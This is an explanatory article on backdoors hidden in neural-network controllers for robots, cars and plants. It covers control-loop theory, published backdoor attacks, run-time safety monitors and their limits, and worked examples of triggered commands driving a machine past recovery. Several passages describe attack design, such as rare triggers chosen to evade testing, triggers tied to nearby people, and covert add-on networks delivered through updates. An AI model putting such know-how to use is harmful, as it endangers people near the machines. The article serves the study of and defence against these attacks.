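# Safety consequences of backdoors in neural-network control loops

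## Control loops, neural controllers and backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a neural network and that appears only when a particular input or event, the trigger, is present. Researchers first studied backdoors in networks that label images, where a triggered backdoor produces a wrong label. Neural networks now also compute commands for physical machines, such as steering angles and wheel speeds. A triggered backdoor in one of these networks causes a wrong movement, and the machine must continue from the position where that movement leaves it.

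### The control loop

Cruise control has all the parts of a control loop. Caltech's *Cruise control* describes a system that senses the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and accelerates or slows the car to close the gap. The speedometer is the sensor, the device that calculates how far to open the throttle is the controller, and the throttle is the actuator. The car itself, with its mass, engine and air resistance, is called the plant. The set speed is the target value. The loop is closed because each command changes the speed that the sensor reads next. Using that reading to correct the next command is called feedback.

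Feedback lets a simple controller handle conditions it has no information about. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulated a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second when the road starts to climb at 4 degrees. The controller receives the car's speed but not the slope. It opens the throttle from 0.17 of its range to almost full, the speed drops less than 1 metre per second below the set speed, and the car is back at the set speed after 20 seconds. In Caltech's version of the example, the same controller brings cars whose masses differ by a factor of three to a new set speed within about five seconds.

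The controller in these simulations is a version of the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which El Mabsout (2025), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, calls by far the most widely used of the controllers that work without a model of the plant. If $e(t)$ is the error, meaning the target minus the measurement, the command is

$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + k_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

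The proportional term opens the throttle further the slower the car is going. On its own, it would leave the car slightly slow on the hill permanently, because the extra throttle lasts only as long as there is an error. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps opening the throttle until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Murray and Åström leave it out, so their controller has only two parameters, $k_p = 0.5$ and $k_i = 0.1$.

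When engineers have a model of the plant, they can calculate the controller instead of tuning it. If the model's equations are linear and the penalty on errors and effort is quadratic, the best controller is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number and adds up the results. Model predictive control (MPC) handles harder cases. At every step, it solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time and applies the first command of the solution.

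A controlled system is stable if it returns towards its target after a disturbance. El Mabsout gives the example of an unstable Segway, whose controller lets the tilt grow until the rider falls off. A controller that corrects too hard or too late can make a loop unstable even when the plant has no fault. To prove that a loop is stable, engineers look for a quantity, much like energy, that shrinks at every step. For an oven with a suitable controller, the gap between the actual and the desired temperature is such a quantity.

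Safety is a separate property. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can be within its limits now but already unable to stay there. For example, a car that has not hit a wall may be too close to stop. Safety therefore depends on whether the system is in the safe set, which contains the states from which some available command can still keep the system clear of harm.

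### How a neural network becomes a controller

Mathematically, a controller is a function $u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k)$ that takes the plant's state $x_k$ and the target $r_k$ at each time step $k$ and returns a command $u_k$. Machine learning researchers call this function a policy. A neural network can serve as $\pi$ because it is also a function, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using data. Engineers train the network by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

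In imitation, the network copies an expert. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) used a conventional controller for a two-wheeled robot, with just two gains, as the expert. They ran it in simulation towards 200 random destinations, logging the robot's position, heading and destination at every step, along with the wheel speeds the controller set. They then trained a network on the resulting 100,000 or so records to give the same wheel speeds for the same situation. Over a test route, the network's accumulated tracking error was 57.84, about 5% worse than the original controller's 54.82. Judging by the layer sizes they list, the network has roughly 100,000 weights. Although this is a very small network, nobody can read its weights and know what the robot will do, as an engineer can with the original controller's two gains.

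Copying a controller that already works can still make sense. Model predictive control, for example, is often too slow for the hardware, while a network trained on its outputs runs much faster and takes the same time at every step. Schoellig and colleagues count only a few uses of this kind on real hardware so far, including power electronics and production-grade control units for cars. A network can also learn by copying a person. Training on human demonstrations is a core part of building the large robot models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. These models often have billions of weights.

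Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries commands and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its weights towards commands that brought higher rewards. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a pole hinged to a cart, which the controller has to swing upright and balance by pushing the cart left, right or not at all. The reward is high when the pole is upright and nearly still and the cart is near the middle of its track. Some pushes during training are random so that the network can find better ones. Training takes a great many attempts, so roboticists usually train the network in a simulator and then transfer it to the real machine. Reinforcement learning has produced controllers for drone racing and four-legged walking. It does not guarantee stability or safety by itself, so a guarantee of either requires additional methods.

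Engineers still prefer PID, LQR or MPC for many practical jobs because these are easier to interpret, more robust or simpler to implement. Neural controllers are most attractive when engineers cannot write a good model of the plant or when the input is as complicated as a camera image.

A machine can use neural networks for perception, planning and low-level control, and a self-driving car may use one for each. In perception, the network turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for example that there is a stop sign ahead. In planning, it decides what the machine should do next, such as stop over the next 30 metres. In low-level control, it sets the brake pressure or the throttle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoor attacks at all three stages: triggered misperception, a hidden bias in planning, and triggered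 harmful actions.

Strictly, only the planning and low-level networks are neural controllers, since they output either the command itself or the target that a lower controller follows. Planners commonly pass their targets to a PID controller, but this gives limited protection because a PID controller that works perfectly will still drive the car accurately to a bad target.

### Backdoors and triggers

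The idea of a backdoored neural network goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who pays someone else to train a network and checks the result on examples that the trainer has never seen. The user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some agreed level. A malicious trainer therefore has two aims, and together they define the problem:

- Without the trigger, the network performs as well as an honest one, so that it passes the user's tests.
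- With the trigger, it does something that the attacker has chosen.

Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored network can misread signs that carry a trigger and still be about as accurate as a normal network on ordinary signs. They trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it, and tested stickers of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored networks misread between 90% and 94% of the stop signs with stickers. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

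The definition carries over to controllers with little change. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending reinforcement-learning systems, describes a backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ in terms of a clean policy $\pi^{cl}$ and a target behaviour $\pi^{tar}$ of the attacker's choosing. In outline,

$$\pi^{bd}(x) \approx \begin{cases} \pi^{cl}(x) & \text{if the trigger is absent,} \\ \pi^{tar}(x) & \text{if the trigger is present.} \end{cases}$$

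The target behavior might be one fixed action repeated, or bad play. In an Atari boxing example from the documentation of TrojAI, a research project on such attacks, the agent fights to win until the trigger appears and from then on lets its opponent hit it.

Triggers for controllers can take many forms besides stickers. *BehaviorGuard* separates instant triggers, such as a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of an image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four consecutive time steps. A trigger can also be a state of the plant. In the robot study by Younesi and colleagues, it is a certain combination of position, heading and destination, so nobody needs to put anything in front of a camera. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation, as TrojAI explains, or the backdoor would activate during testing and be discovered. A trigger is most useful to an attacker who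 can produce it at will, but a natural event also works if it occurs only when the attacker would want the misbehaviour.

### What sets a backdoor apart from other faults

Controllers can fail without sabotage. Even cruise control has a well-known fault, called windup. In Murray and Åström's simulation of a car on a 6-degree hill, the throttle reaches its limit but a plain controller keeps adding up error, and the surplus then holds the throttle open for too long. A small correction to the control law fixes this. Learned controllers also make mistakes without being tampered with, and often make more of them. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, found that a network trained by ordinary imitation on an autonomous racing task broke its limits in 15% of episodes. A better training method reduced this to 1%.

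The more often mistakes like these happen, the more likely testing is to expose them. A controller that fails in 15% of episodes would almost certainly fail at least once in a hundred test episodes, and one that fails in 1% of episodes would do so about 63% of the time. A backdoor adds nothing to the failure rate when its trigger is absent, and the attacker has chosen a trigger that will be absent during testing.

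An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to find a weakness the network happens to have and use whatever pattern exploits it. With a backdoor, the attacker has tampered with the network in advance and can choose the pattern freely, so the pattern may be much less conspicuous. The US standards institute NIST also distinguishes evasion of a finished model from poisoning in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), according to the OECD's summary.

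Showing the same trigger to a network that has no backdoor helps separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger itself. *When the World Lies* (2026) did this with world models, which are networks that predict how the surroundings will change and that a controller relies on to pick its actions. It applied the trigger to clean models, repaired by further training, in eight simulated tasks. Performance hardly changed in most of them, and a simulated walker scored 940 both with and without the trigger. In an arm-reaching task, success fell from 81% to 52%, so the trigger alone disrupted the controller there. But it did not push the controller's actions towards the attacker's target in any of the eight tasks, which shows that this steering came from the tampered model.

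The term "data poisoning" can be confusing because it covers attacks with different purposes. Gu and colleagues poisoned training data to install their backdoors. Other attackers poison data only to make a model perform badly, which is easier to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a jointly trained model in which poisoning 10% of the data caused it to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Any check on held-out examples would have shown the damage, and the model would probably never have gone into use.

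### Where a backdoor can enter

An attacker can insert a backdoor through the training data. Modern datasets can contain as many as a billion items from many contributors, and according to TrojAI it is impractical to clean or monitor them all. When training is outsourced, the case that Gu and colleagues started from, the trainer controls the whole process.

A ready-made model from a vendor or a public repository carries the same risk, and retraining it for a new job does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When a network without a backdoor was retrained in the same way, its accuracy fell only from 72.7% on ordinary signs to 70.2% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor had therefore survived the retraining,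 though in a weaker form.

After training, an attacker can still alter a model while a vendor stores it, while it is being delivered to the customer, or through a remote software update. Each route requires a different kind of access. Younesi and colleagues consider an attacker who leaves the original controller's weights unchanged and adds a small second network beside it through the supply chain or an update. They concede that a few lines of ordinary malicious code could do the same damage. But an auditor could find those lines by reading the code, whereas the added network looks like another harmless component and contains no explicit malicious instructions.

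## Three views of how serious the danger is

Researchers disagree about how much the people who build and run physical machines should worry about backdoors in neural controllers. Some regard them as a grave new hazard, some think engineers can contain them, and some doubt that attackers would bother to use them. Most have written about only one part of the problem, and many of their arguments are compatible, so the three views do not belong to organised camps.

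### A distinct and grave hazard

The case for alarm comes mostly from security researchers who build backdoors to study their effects. They consider a backdoored controller worse than an ordinary faulty one because tests do not reveal the fault, an attacker decides when it will appear, and it results in physical movement.

A backdoor trigger can look ordinary and still be too rare to turn up in tests. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) put a backdoor into the controller of a simulated self-driving car designed to smooth out traffic jams. The triggers are combinations of the speeds and positions of nearby cars, chosen to be close to genuine traffic data so that the poisoned training examples would be hard to pick out. To find the backdoor by driving the car, a tester would have to reproduce one particular traffic situation out of countless possible ones.

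An ordinary fault often causes no accident because nobody happens to be nearby when it occurs. Suppose a fault is active for one hour in every 10,000, and the machine is close to people for one hour in every 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in about one hour in 10 million. An attacker can remove this protection by making closeness to people part of the trigger, so that the fault appears only when someone is nearby.

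The attacker may not even have to be present. In the attack that Younesi and colleagues describe, the trigger is a spot near the charging station, which the robot visits regularly. The robot could run for months without incident, then speed up at that spot and hit something. The researchers point out that the owner might take this for a "freak accident", such as a sudden sensor error. The owner would then probably put the robot back to work with the backdoor still in it.

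Finally, a backdoor in a control loop can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a collision, whereas a wrong label in a database can be corrected before anyone acts on it. *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and Euom, 2025) makes the broadest claim of this kind. It says that backdoors in neural control loops can escape even rigorous testing and verification, and that a triggered backdoor can directly compromise both the stability of the system and human safety. The paper presents this as an experimental finding, but its experiment put a backdoor into a model that raises alarms at a water-treatment plant, not into a controller. It supports the claim by citing three other papers, one of which is about deceiving a car's laser sensor and another about hiding attacks from detectors in industrial plants. The claim is a plausible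 inference from related work, but Kim, Kim and Euom did not measure it.

The hazard may not depend on neural networks. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) planted hidden weaknesses in PID and LQR controllers, which have only a few adjustable numbers. Engineers often tune these numbers using recorded data. If an attacker alters the data, the resulting controller can drive normally but overreact when the car in front speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm. An engineer could read every number in such a controller and still miss the weakness, because it lies in how the controller and the car respond together.

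### A fault that engineering can contain

The opposing argument is that safety should never have depended on the neural controller. If a trusted monitor can always override the controller before the machine leaves its safe limits, a malicious controller is no more dangerous than a faulty one. This argument is reconstructed from the literature on run-time assurance, which studies such monitors. Most of that literature is about software too complex to verify, not about backdoors.

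*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a pump that gives painkillers after surgery. The patient presses a button to get more morphine, and too much could be fatal. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the button is pressed. Sha applies the same reasoning to software. If a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, a simple program can check whether its output is in order, and a slow but verified sorting program can take over if it is not.

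A command to a physical machine is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to have a monitor check an easier question, whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. The monitor allows any command that passes this test, even a poor one, and rejects the rest.

The notation in Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, shows why this should work against an attacker too. Let $x$ be the state of the plant, $u_{\text{des}}$ the command that the neural controller asks for, and $g(x, u_{\text{des}})$ the command that the monitor actually sends. Let $F$ give the plant's next state, and let $\mathcal{C}_S$ be the safe set. In a simplified form, the monitor has to satisfy

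$$F\big(x,\; g(x, u_{\text{des}})\big) \in \mathcal{C}_S \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{C}_S \text{ and every } u_{\text{des}}.$$

A plant that starts in the safe set is then still in it after one step, and so after every later step. The condition covers every command, whether the network that issues it is badly trained, broken or backdoored. It also removes the attacker's advantage of timing, since the monitor would never let a disastrous command through. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

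They also describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that already runs controllers it has no reason to trust. Outside users submit programs through a website, and the laboratory runs them on a group of small robots. Checking each program beforehand would take the operators too long, so a filter adjusts any commands that would make the robots collide.

One paper in this literature, *S3A* (2012), does consider attackers. Mohan, Bak and colleagues wrote it after the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and drove motors outside their safe range. They argue that the plant stays safe even if malware infects the complex controller, provided that the monitor and the backup controller run on separate, trusted hardware. They note that earlier designs of this type were mainly meant to make complex systems easier to verify.

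Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) update the argument in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to treat AI components as "untrusted black boxes" and to check or guard them from outside while they run. They consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy from within, and they agree with the people who find backdoors alarming that testing is not enough.

All of this depends on the trusted layer being trustworthy. Sha requires that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always acts in time. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guarantee comes from a model of the plant and is invalid if the real plant behaves too differently from the model. They also warn that a monitor adds cost and gives attackers another target.

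Cameras make containment harder because a monitor that has to recognise a pedestrian may itself need a neural network, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, and that network could carry a backdoor too. The alarm model of Kim and colleagues is a precedent, and *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes another backdoor in a learned fault detector. Burbano and colleagues show that even a simple PID backup may not be safe if engineers tuned it on data that an attacker could alter. The argument for containment is therefore strongest when the monitor uses simple, verified code and reliable measurements, and when the supplier of the neural controller cannot alter the monitor.

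A monitor also prevents only the harms its designers considered when they defined the safe set. Younesi and colleagues describe a second attack in which the robot stops short of its charger. A collision monitor would not intervene, since a stationary robot is not about to hit anything. A stopped robot in a shop would be a nuisance, but stopping a pump that supplies a town with water could itself be a serious harm.

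### A remote threat beside ordinary attacks

Other researchers accept that a backdoor could do damage but doubt that anyone would choose one. To use a backdoor against a plant, an attacker has to gain access to the training data, the model or its updates, and design a trigger that the tests will miss. The attacker then has to wait for the operator to install the model, and the operator might retrain or replace it in the meantime. An intruder who finds a control device on the open internet with a weak password can send the harmful command directly.

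Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers and defenders both act according to cost. Academic papers describe thousands of sophisticated attacks on machine learning, but the few recorded real-world failures mostly involved people guessing or using crude tricks. A model is also only one component of a larger system, so an attacker can often ignore it and attack another part. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritise such attacks when many more common ones already get past its defences.

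The assumptions behind backdoor research are also open to question. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work with AI in industry about who can access their data and models. They concluded that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker. In particular, backdoor researchers tend to assume that an attacker can alter a larger share of the training data than companies would let an outsider touch. The usual attack also requires access twice, first to install the backdoor and later to present the trigger.

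This is good evidence about priorities, but it does not show that nobody will attack a controller in this way. The case studies in Apruzzese and colleagues concern spam, phishing and a contest in evading detectors. A spammer needs a method that is easy to repeat, whereas someone who wants to damage one plant without being identified might accept far more effort. Stuxnet was an elaborate attack of that kind that went undetected for months. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that no one can rule out powerful adversaries turning to machine learning models in future.

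Grosse and colleagues likewise found that all six types of attack they examined, including backdoors, are relevant in practice. They still recommend defences because some attacks need little access. Their objection about training data applies less well to an attacker who supplies the whole model or tampers with an update. When the trigger is a place the robot will visit anyway, the attacker needs access only once.

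### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once the danger is broken into parts. Roughly,

$$\text{expected harm} = p_{\text{attempt}} \times p_{\text{missed}} \times p_{\text{uncontained}} \times H.$$

Here $p_{\text{attempt}}$ is the chance that someone plants a backdoor and arranges for its trigger to occur, $p_{\text{missed}}$ is the chance that testing does not find it first, $p_{\text{uncontained}}$ is the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it, and $H$ is the harm that follows. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The three views could all be right about the same machine. Researchers who find backdoors alarming mostly argue that $p_{\text{missed}}$ and $H$ are large, the engineers argue that a good monitor makes $p_{\text{uncontained}}$ small, and the sceptics argue that $p_{\text{attempt}}$ is small.

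However, the factors are not independent, so the views can conflict. An attacker who can choose targets will prefer a machine with no monitor, so the average quality of safeguards is a poor guide to the machines attackers would pick. If operators fix their passwords and take their devices off the internet, attackers lose easier ways in, and a backdoor becomes more attractive. If a manufacturer installs one model in thousands of machines, a single backdoor can affect them all, which increases the possible harm and makes the attack more worth the effort.

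The views also lead to different spending decisions. An operator with a small budget and exposed control devices has good reason to secure the devices first. But a monitor also protects against the ordinary mistakes of learned controllers, so it is easier to justify than a defence that works only against backdoors. An operator can install one without first settling how likely a backdoor is.

### The questions in dispute

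Six questions decide how much weight each view deserves:

- Does feedback correct a triggered command or amplify it? A control loop can absorb a hill or a gust of wind, but here the fault is in the controller that does the correcting. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit a system's own dynamics to turn small errors into catastrophic failures.
- Do laboratory results carry over to infrastructure? Many of the experiments involve simulated cars and robots. A power grid or water plant has different physics, slower or faster processes, and operators who may step in.
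- Is infrastructure different from ordinary software? Physical damage may be impossible to reverse, but plants also have mechanical limits and a long tradition of safety engineering that most software lacks.
- Can tests or mathematical proofs find the backdoor before the controller goes into use? If they can, much of the case for alarm falls away.
- Can independent safeguards contain a backdoor that the tests have missed? The answer depends on whether the safeguard can measure the danger reliably, act in time and stay out of the attacker's reach.
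- Would anyone use a backdoor when easier attacks are available? What matters here is who the attacker is, what access they already have and how much they value staying hidden.

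## How a triggered command makes a control loop unsafe

Feedback corrects a bad command only if a working controller takes over while the actuator is still strong enough to bring the plant back. What happens before then depends mostly on the plant, as a loop with a single state variable can show.

### A loop that works

Let $x(k)$ be how far a machine has strayed from its target at step $k$, such as the lean of a self-balancing scooter, and let $u(k)$ be the command. The plant is

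$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad -1 \le u(k) \le 1.$$

Without a command, any error grows by 20% per step, so the plant is unstable on its own. $u$ is limited because every motor, valve and brake has a maximum. Suppose the machine is damaged when $x$ reaches 10 or $-10$.

The normal controller is $u = -0.7x$. Substituting it gives $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k)$, so the controller halves small errors at each step. Once the error exceeds about 1.43, $0.7x$ exceeds the actuator's limit of 1, so the correction stays at 1.

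This loop recovers easily from a single bad command. If the machine is at $x = 1$ and receives a full push in the wrong direction, it moves to 2.2. The normal controller then brings it to 1.64 and 0.97, and halves the error at each step after that. The loop also tolerates a steady wind. If the wind adds 0.2 to the state at every step, the error settles at 0.4.

The general name for this is input-to-state stability. Schoellig and colleagues define it to mean that the error stays below the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting error and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest disturbance so far. This guarantee covers outside disturbances as long as the control rule stays the same. A triggered backdoor changes the rule, so the guarantee no longer applies.

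### The point of no return

When $x$ is positive, the strongest possible correction is $u = -1$. It reduces the error only if

$$1.2x - 1 < x, \quad\text{that is, if } x < 5.$$

At $x = 5$, a full correction keeps the machine there. Beyond 5, the error grows faster than the actuator can reduce it. Under full correction, a machine at 6 moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and passes 10 after nine steps. The same happens on the negative side, so the safe set contains the states from −5 to 5.

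A machine at $x = 6$ is undamaged and may look fine, but no permitted command can save it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls such states inevitable collision states and describes them as typical of robot navigation. The safe set also depends on what counts as harm. If there were a wall at $x = 3$ that the scooter could hit, the safe set would end there, even though the actuator can bring it back from further out.

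Disturbances also shrink the safe set, because the actuator has to use some of its strength to counter them. With the gust of 0.2 blowing outwards, only 0.8 is left for correction, and the point of no return moves from 5 to 4. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002) point out in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* that any unstable plant needs a minimum amount of control effort. If noise or disturbances push the required effort past the actuator's limits, stabilising the plant may be impossible.

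Real machines have several state variables, so the edge of the safe set is a surface rather than a number. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) maps this surface for a laboratory helicopter with two motors, which must not hit the table beneath it. When the helicopter is descending at 0.3 radians per second, there is a band of low positions above the table where the motors may be too weak to stop it in time. Engineers can compute the edge by working backwards from the harmful states, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The operator of a complicated machine may therefore not know where the edge is.

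If a trigger sets the command to zero when the machine is at $x = 1$, the error grows by 20% per step and reaches 4.30 at step 8 and 5.16 at step 9. The normal controller can still recover if the trigger ends at step 8. If it ends at step 9, the error passes 10 after another 19 steps, even with the controller pushing back at full strength.

A trigger that reverses the sign of the command works faster. The controller pushes outwards, at full strength from the second step on, and the state moves to 1.9, 3.28, 4.94 and then 6.92. After three steps the machine is only just recoverable. The first full correction moves it from 4.94 to 4.92, and it takes 23 steps to get back below 1. After four steps it can no longer be recovered. A filter that replaced any command about to carry the state past 5 would prevent this, if it measured $x$ correctly.

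### A test for stability

For a linear loop with several state variables, engineers write $x(k+1) = A_{cl}\,x(k)$, where the matrix $A_{cl}$ combines the plant and the controller. The spectral radius $\rho(A_{cl})$ is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how fast its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink. The loop is stable if and only if

$$\rho(A_{cl}) < 1.$$

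With one state variable, the spectral radius is the absolute value of the number that multiplies $x$. It is 0.5 with the normal controller, 1.2 with the command at zero, and $1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9$ with the sign reversed. A backdoored controller can therefore pass the test without the trigger and fail it with the trigger.

The test also ignores the actuator's limits. The normal controller passes comfortably even though it cannot stabilise a machine at $x = 6$. A controller with a limited actuator can stabilise an unstable plant only within some region. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, lists this among the basic facts about such plants and gives the example of the Saab Gripen, a fighter aircraft that was unstable by design. A prototype crashed on landing in 1989, and investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations in which the control surfaces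 reached their limits.

### A forced extreme command

An attacker may choose a single fixed command as the target behaviour. According to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, a successful backdoor makes the controller issue that command in any triggered state, however severe the consequences. While the trigger lasts, the command does not depend on the measurements, so the loop has no feedback.

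If the fixed command is a full outward push, the machine in the example goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, crossing the point of no return at 5 on step 3. No other permitted command gets it there sooner. If the machine starts exactly on target, at $x = 0$, a full push still takes it past 5 on step 4, whereas reversing or zeroing the command has no effect because there is no error to grow.

*TrojanTO* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that force a particular action from those that only aim to make an agent perform badly over time. It argues that forcing an action gives the attacker finer control, since one action at a critical moment can be irreversible. In the example, the machine quickly recovers from one outward push at $x = 1$, but the same push at $x = 4$ takes it to 5.8, where it can no longer recover.

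A backdoor might also control only one of several actuators. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) proves that if the lost actuators can overpower the working ones in some direction, the working ones cannot hold the system at its target. Suppose the scooter has a second, healthy actuator. If the healthy actuator's limit is 0.8, the backdoored one can drive the scooter away even from $x = 0$. If its limit is 1.5, the healthy actuator can cancel the attack as long as the error is no more than 2.5.

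### Lost or reversed feedback

The effect of losing the command depends on what the plant does without one. When Younesi and colleagues multiplied their robot's wheel speeds by zero, the robot stopped, because a wheeled robot on a level floor stays where it is. A self-balancing scooter with the same backdoor would fall over.

Some aircraft leave much less time to correct an error than the scooter does. Stein describes the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions its errors could grow at a rate of 6 per second, which means an uncorrected error would double about every 0.12 seconds. If the controller of such an aircraft fails, he says, "you eject or you die". The X-29 therefore carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups.

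Reversed feedback is worse than none because the controller pushes the machine further off course, and pushes harder as the error grows. Ordinary feedback is negative, meaning that it opposes the error, which requires a sign change somewhere in the loop. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that more than one component can provide this sign change. A backdoor could therefore reverse the loop by flipping the sign of the command, or of a measurement before it reaches a controller that works correctly. Either way, an error of 0.1 in the example grows past 5 in 7 steps, compared with 22 steps when the command is zero.

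### Amplification at one frequency

A loop can be stable and still react violently to a particular rhythm. Its frequency response gives, for each frequency, the size of the oscillation that comes out relative to the one that goes in. The H-infinity norm is the largest gain at any frequency:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\, \sigma_{\max}\!\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big).$$

Here $G$ is the frequency response and $\omega$ is the frequency. For a loop with several inputs and outputs, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest amplification. For a loop with one input and one output, it is the ratio of output to input.

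In the example, suppose an outside disturbance $d(k)$ pushes the machine at every step, so that $x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + d(k)$. The gain at frequency $\omega$ is then $1/|e^{j\omega} - a|$. With the normal controller, $a = 0.5$, and the gain falls from 2 for a constant disturbance to 0.67 for one that changes sign at every step. The H-infinity norm is the largest gain, which is 2.

A controller that overreacts, $u = -2.1x$, gives $a = -0.9$, so the loop passes the stability test. It handles a constant disturbance better than the normal controller, with a gain of 0.53, but its gain for an alternating disturbance is 10. A disturbance that alternates between 0.04 and −0.04 builds up into swings of 0.4 in each direction, 15 times larger than with the normal controller. An engineer who tested both controllers only with constant disturbances would therefore wrongly choose the one that overreacts.

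The poisoned cruise controllers of Burbano and colleagues rely on this kind of amplification. Their control law stays the same during the attack, whereas in the other forms of harm the trigger changes what the controller does. The attacker only has to supply an input with the right rhythm.

Small, repeated disturbances are a concern for neural controllers in general. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) studied disturbances that stay below a fixed size but continue indefinitely. They warn that a small change in a network's input can alter its command enough to destabilise the plant or drive it into an unsafe region.

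### A wrong target for a sound controller

Suppose that a backdoored planner sends a target $r$ and a sound lower controller applies

$$u = -0.7\,(x - r) - 0.2\,r.$$

The second term supplies the steady push needed to hold the machine at $r$. As long as the command stays within its limits, the controller halves the distance to the target at each step. If a trigger changes the target from 0 to 4, the state goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.1 and 3.55 and settles at 4. The spectral radius is still 0.5, so the loop passes the usual stability test.

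Whether this causes harm depends on what is at 4. If there is a wall at 3, the machine hits it even though the control loop is stable. If damage starts only at 10, the machine is unharmed for now, but a single outward push would take it past the point where the controller can bring it back.

A control loop can be stable even when its target is unsafe, as when cruise control holds a car at exactly 100 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Feedback increases the danger because the cruise control compensates for any hill or headwind that would have slowed the car.

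A forced burst of speed can also be dangerous without making the loop unstable. To make their robot speed up near its charger, Younesi and colleagues multiplied its wheel speeds by ten. Their original controller sets the forward speed to 0.2 times the remaining distance and updates every 0.2 seconds, so on a straight approach the robot covers 4% of that distance per step, or 40% under the attack. The robot still converges on its destination, but it moves much too fast for the safety of anyone in the way.

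A briefly unstable loop, however, may do no damage. Reversing the sign for three steps makes the example loop unstable for those steps, but its state never leaves the safe set.

### What decides the severity

The table shows how many triggered steps it takes for the machine in the example to pass 5.

| Starting error | Command set to zero | Feedback reversed | Full outward push |
|---|---|---|---|
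| 0.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A machine that operates close to the edge of its safe set, perhaps because this is faster or cheaper, has very little time to recover from a triggered command. An attacker who can make the trigger depend on the machine's state can also wait until the machine is near that edge.

If errors grew by 5% per step instead of 20%, the point of no return would be at 20 instead of 5, because a full correction could overcome the growth of an error four times as large. A full push starting at the target would take 15 steps to reach that point instead of 4. The length of a step matters just as much, because four steps of 0.1 seconds would end before anyone could react, while four steps of ten minutes would leave time to make a phone call.

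A stronger actuator gives limited protection. Doubling the limit on the command moves the point of no return from 5 to 10. If the trigger only zeroes the command, the machine now takes 13 steps to get there from $x = 1$ instead of 9. But if the backdoor forces a full push, that push doubles too, so the machine still gets there from the target in 4 steps.

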